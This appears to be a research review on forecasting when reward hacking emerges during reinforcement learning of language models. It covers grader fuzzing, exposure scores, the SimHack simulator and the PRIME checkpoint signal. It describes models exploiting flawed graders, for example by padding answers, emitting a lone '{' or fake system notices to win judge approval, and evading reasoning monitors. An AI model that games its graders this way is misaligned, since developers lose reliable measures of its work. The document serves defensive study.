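An adversarial holdout can show which exploits a grader accepts, but not which of them a policy will learn. A developer with a long list of flaws would want to predict that and how long training can run before cheating spreads. The leakiness audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found the exercises where weak tests later rewarded wrong code, but the model was already making most of those mistakes. Several other studies from 2026 try to forecast exploits that start out rare and then become dominant.

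### Fuzzing a grader with wrong answers

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to graders for arithmetic, tool calls and short programs. For each kind of task, Ray wrote a lax grader with typical bugs and a strict one without them, then ran both on the same generated answers. Any answer that the lax grader accepts and the strict one rejects points to a bug.

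Suppose the task is to add 17 and 25, and the response is "42 seems too low. Final answer: 52." The lax grader takes the first number in the text, 42, and gives full reward. The strict grader reads the number marked as the final answer, 52, and gives no reward.

Ray also added the strict grader's checks one at a time to see which ones mattered. Requiring a marked final answer cut accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28 out of 120. A check for contradictory final answers caught none of the remaining errors, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For tool calls, checking the values in each field cut errors from 374 to 187 out of 500.

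The lax graders accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, and the strict graders accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and designed the answers to trigger them, so these rates can't be applied to graders in actual use.

Ray then tested whether simple optimisers would find the bugs. One, a tiny form of reinforcement learning, chose among fixed response templates and raised the probability of those that earned reward. When trained with the lax arithmetic grader, it reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 17% of its answers. When trained with the strict grader, it reached an average reward of 0.91, and that grader accepted 91% of its answers.

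The exploits were easy for the optimisers to find, though. Two random tries found an arithmetic exploit in 94 of 100 trials, as expected if about three quarters of the templates were exploits. Ray didn't train a language model, and exploits are far rarer among the responses one might write. Exploiting the arithmetic bug also requires the right number to appear in the response, so a model that can't do the sum gains little from it. A tool-call grader that ignores the values is more dangerous, because a model can pass it without knowing the right ones.

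Two open-source checkers show how fuzzing results can mislead. A mathematics checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 supposedly wrong answers, but all ten gave the right number in a sentence without marking it as final. Whether accepting them is an error depends on the task's rules. A checker for structured data accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore include how many cases the grader could process.

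### Predicting the kind of failure

Fuzzing counts a grader's errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how such errors would affect a model during training. The model they trained explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role. A program can identify exactly which features determined each decision, so the team had a perfect grader to compare with flawed ones.

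Before training, they measured each flawed grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also checked whether each grader scored explanations too high or too low on average.

One flawed grader rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision. Those features still settle it when irrelevant ones are added, so the grader couldn't detect padding. Its selection error was 21%, and its scores were too high. The model trained on it learned to pad, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The flawed grader's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the perfect grader raised the true score to 0.87.

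Selection error alone doesn't predict the outcome of training. A grader that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50%, no better than a coin toss, but the true score barely changed. The model already got nearly every decision right, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal. Predicting this required a short pilot run as well as the audit.

With both, Arunkumar and colleagues could predict whether a model would pad its answers, stop learning, learn more slowly or be unaffected. They couldn't reliably predict the size of the damage, which didn't replicate across models and training setups, and five preregistered attempts to explain it were inconclusive.

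### Why the starting policy matters

A flaw can affect training only if the policy happens to trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a forecast for judge models that compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, like a single bracket. The forecast uses an exploit's exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

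exposure = N × p × a

An exploit's exposure is N × p × a, where N is the number of attempts per step, p is the share of the starting policy's attempts that use the exploit, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 attempts per step, an exploit that the policy uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 2.56.

The team studied 14 families of empty or meaningless answers, including random characters, the word "True", fake system notices and the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it. To test whether the judges would accept such answers, they submitted a typical one from each family for 471 problems.

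A judge's accuracy on normal answers predicted these results poorly. R1-Distill-Verifier was 97.9% accurate on normal answers but accepted "{" on 63% of the problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted "{" on only 13%. A third judge, xVerify, accepted no family's answer on more than 0.4% of the problems.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote exploits by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 attempts fell into any of the 14 families. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the team rotated these shares across three starting models so that each family had each share once. The rotation let them separate the effect of how often the policy already used an exploit from the effect of how readily the judge accepted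 it.

They then measured how often each starting model produced each family, recorded the forecasts, and trained for 300 steps using only the judge's scores as reward. They counted a family as exploited when the share of its wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the family with the highest exposure was exploited first. Choosing the family that the judge accepted most often would have been right in six of those runs, and choosing the one that the policy wrote most often would have been right in two. In five runs, the family exploited first was highest on neither measure.

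These 12 runs came from only three starting models, so they aren't fully independent. The team then ran a harder test with six new starting models and two exploit families in each. They chose the pairs so that exposure favoured one family while acceptance or frequency alone favoured the other. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Exploit | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Result |
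|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" found the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Exploited first, step 60 |
| | Claim that the answer follows from theorems | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Not exploited |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Exploited first, step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Exploited later, step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that the answer follows from theorems | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Exploited first, step 60 |
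| | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Not exploited |

The forecast was right in all six runs. It also predicted the timing fairly well, because exploitation tended to take off after a few hundred rewarded exploits. Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the wait. For the first exploit in the table, the predicted step was 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. All six exploits took off within their windows, but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

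### Where the exposure forecast fails

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one family with a fixed rule and predicted which of the others would be exploited first. They were right in three. In the fourth, they predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's attempts overall. GRPO compares each attempt with others in its group, so the notice received almost no advantage and never spread. A refined score corrects for this by subtracting the average acceptance rate, but its prediction for that run was also wrong.

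Exposure also can't predict what happens after the first exploit spreads. In three of the six two-family runs, the other family later overtook the one that spread first. Once "{" makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts "{". The judge accepts "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so it then gets an above-average reward and can spread despite its low initial exposure.

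Task difficulty also matters. Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy had rarely solved before training. On these, the judges accepted about a fifth of early attempts, and an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier problems, they accepted about two thirds, which lowered the advantage to between 0.7 and 0.8. Even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare on the easier problems. The easy and hard problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

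On hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 main runs in which some family had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the eight seeded runs below that level. Lower exposure may still be unsafe, because Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an exploit that spread from a much lower level.

The company, which provides tools for reinforcement learning, gave a one-billion-parameter model a hidden reward for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the stories at first, an exposure of about 0.2 in a batch of 128. By step 100, it appeared in 48%. Words that were more common at the start spread faster. "Copper" started at 0.31% and appeared in more than half of the stories after 45 steps, while "forgotten" started at 7.8% and took 11.

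The difference may be partly because a model can add a word to a story and still do the task, whereas a lone bracket replaces the whole answer. Prime Intellect also used a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times higher than in the experiments with judges. A level found to be safe in one training setup therefore can't be assumed safe in another.

### Forecasting onset with SimHack

Lyu and colleagues kept most training settings fixed and predicted which exploit would come first. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues asked when a known exploit would take over if the settings changed. They define onset as the step at which cheats first make up half of the attempts. They also built a simulator from their LeetCode runs, which they also call SimHack.

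They argue that the starting model alone isn't enough to predict the onset of cheating, because the whole training recipe matters. A higher starting rate of cheating didn't always lead to an earlier onset, and the same starting model reached onset at very different steps when they changed the learning rate, task order or number of attempts per task. Starting with easy tasks made onset earlier, perhaps because it grouped the hard tasks late in training, when few honest solutions competed with the cheats.

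This is consistent with Prime Intellect's finding that common words spread faster, since that experiment compared words under a single recipe. An exploit's starting rate can help rank it against others within one recipe without predicting how it will behave under another.

SimHack predicts onset without training the target model:

1. For each task, it starts with the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a cheat or neither, measured on the untrained target model.
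2. It selects the tasks that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws the required number of imaginary attempts from these probabilities.
3. It compares the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities. A rewarded cheat on one task can also make cheating more likely on others.
4. It repeats this for the whole run, then simulates the run 100 times to get a range of onset steps.

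In simplified form, the new probabilities are proportional to

α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens behaviour that a task already has, and β adds influence from the latest attempts, including those on other tasks. The team estimated both from reference runs, which are completed training runs with a record of how often the model cheated on each task.

The main test used ten reference runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict onset in a four-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. The larger model was also trained ten times with each recipe. The baseline used five of those actual runs to predict the median onset of the other five.

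| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack's error | Error using five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random task order, first version | 13% | 17% |
| Random task order, second version | 14% | 28% |
| Tasks with most cheating first | 8% | 27% |
| Tasks with most cheating last | 18% | 45% |
| Easy tasks first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 attempts per task | 19% | 40% |
| 64 attempts per task | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
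| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onset, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. The two zeros are probably cases where no run reached onset, because the team recorded the final step when that happened. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 13%.

A simulation can predict onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onset varies so much by chance that the median of five runs is a rough estimate. More real runs would make a stronger baseline. A developer deciding when to stop cares more about unusually early onset than about the median. On the team's measure of error for the earliest fifth of runs, SimHack was only slightly better than the real runs on average (7.9% against 8.3%), and it was much worse with 32 attempts per task (14.4% against 3.8%).

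Deng and colleagues then used SimHack, the simulator, to choose among task orders they had designed to delay cheating. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with the four orders SimHack ranked best than with four ordinary orders. The model also solved slightly more tasks honestly before onset. But the team didn't train on any of the designs SimHack ranked poorly, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator's choices and how much from the designs themselves.

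The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model took about 49. By that count, simulation takes less compute than real runs once a developer wants to compare three recipes. But the count excludes the attempts used to measure the starting probabilities. The team made 1,024 attempts at each of 992 tasks, or about a million in total, while an average run of the larger model has around 50,000. These attempts involve no weight updates and can be reused for every recipe with the same starting model, but they still raise the number of recipes a developer must compare before simulation saves compute.

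The main limitation is that someone must already know about the exploit and be able to detect it, because the reference runs need labels for cheating. The new recipe must also use the same tasks as the reference runs. If a known flaw is easy to fix, like test overwriting, the developer should fix it instead of forecasting it.

### Warnings from a run already under way

Other forecasts need checkpoints from the run itself. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looks for signs that a model has learned how to fool its grader, an ability the paper calls PRIME.

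They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests that allowed the same three exploits as Golechha and colleagues' reproduction. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

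On average, the score passed 0.35 around step 124, and sustained cheating began around step 164. Beigi and colleagues define sustained cheating as a cheating rate of at least 25% in two tests in a row, so their onset isn't directly comparable with SimHack's. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and a developer would need to check it on new runs before relying on the 40-step warning.

The score adds information beyond the current cheating rate. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time but had high scores were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%.

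The score measures how much a model can work out about its grader, not how inclined it is to cheat. In one comparison, an instruction-tuned Llama model had the highest score but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models.

The study also shows why repairing a grader mid-run may not be enough. When the team switched to a complete set of tests at step 180, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score barely changed. They restored the flawed tests 80 steps later, and cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas reaching that level had taken 164 steps the first time. A developer who finds an exploit late should therefore consider both repairing the grader and going back to a checkpoint from before the PRIME score rose.

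EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes another method that needs checkpoints. The researchers begin the model's reasoning with a few words from a copy trained to cheat and measure how often the model then cheats. They scale the result down according to how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was about three in a billion, while the real rate was about three in ten thousand.

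The trend was more useful than the estimate. The trend over the first two checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that would later exceed a 10% rate from those that wouldn't. But most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, which made them easy to distinguish from the positive cases. The training was also supervised, so the method still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

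EleutherAI found that most of the earliest exploits followed ordinary reasoning with no mention of cheating, as if the model had found them by accident. A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning could therefore miss cheating when it would be easiest to stop.

### What a forecast could decide

These forecasts are most useful for deciding what to repair. Fuzzing finds bugs, and exposure shows which to fix first. But fixing only the most urgent bug helps little. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had dominated an earlier run, another became common instead, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than in that run.

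Replacing the judge may work better. No run with xVerify led to exploitation. The team also audited a newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and calculated exposures below 0.17 for the only two families it accepted. They left it out of their experiments because they expected no exploitation, and that expectation is a good reason for a developer to choose it.

A developer can also retrain a judge on the exploits it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. A new search still found answers that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so the developer has to repeat the audit after retraining.

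Shortening a run is riskier because half of the attempts are already cheats at SimHack's onset, so a run that stops just before then has been rewarding cheating for some time. The resulting model may look mostly honest and then quickly start cheating in its next round of training, as the models in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game did. A shorter run makes sense only if it ends well before the earliest simulated onset and the developer checks the final model for cheating.

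Developers can use the forecasts to decide which exploits to count and how often. In the run where "{" became the dominant exploit, the predicted window opened at step 32 or 33, and exploitation began at step 40. Checking every ten steps would have caught the start, which checking every 50 would have missed. The developer should keep counting the other families after the first exploit appears, because one with low exposure may take over later. A PRIME test at the same intervals could justify pausing a run before cheating becomes common.

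Cancelling a run based on a forecast alone is reasonable when an exploit has high exposure, the tasks are hard for the policy, and nobody can repair or replace the grader. The 4,000 attempts needed are only about 5% of the number in one of Lyu and colleagues' training runs.

A low forecast is much weaker grounds for letting a run go ahead, because it covers only the exploits someone thought to look for. Even if 4,000 attempts contain none of those exploits, the exposure could still be as high as 0.19, and the "Tuesday" exploit spread from about that level.
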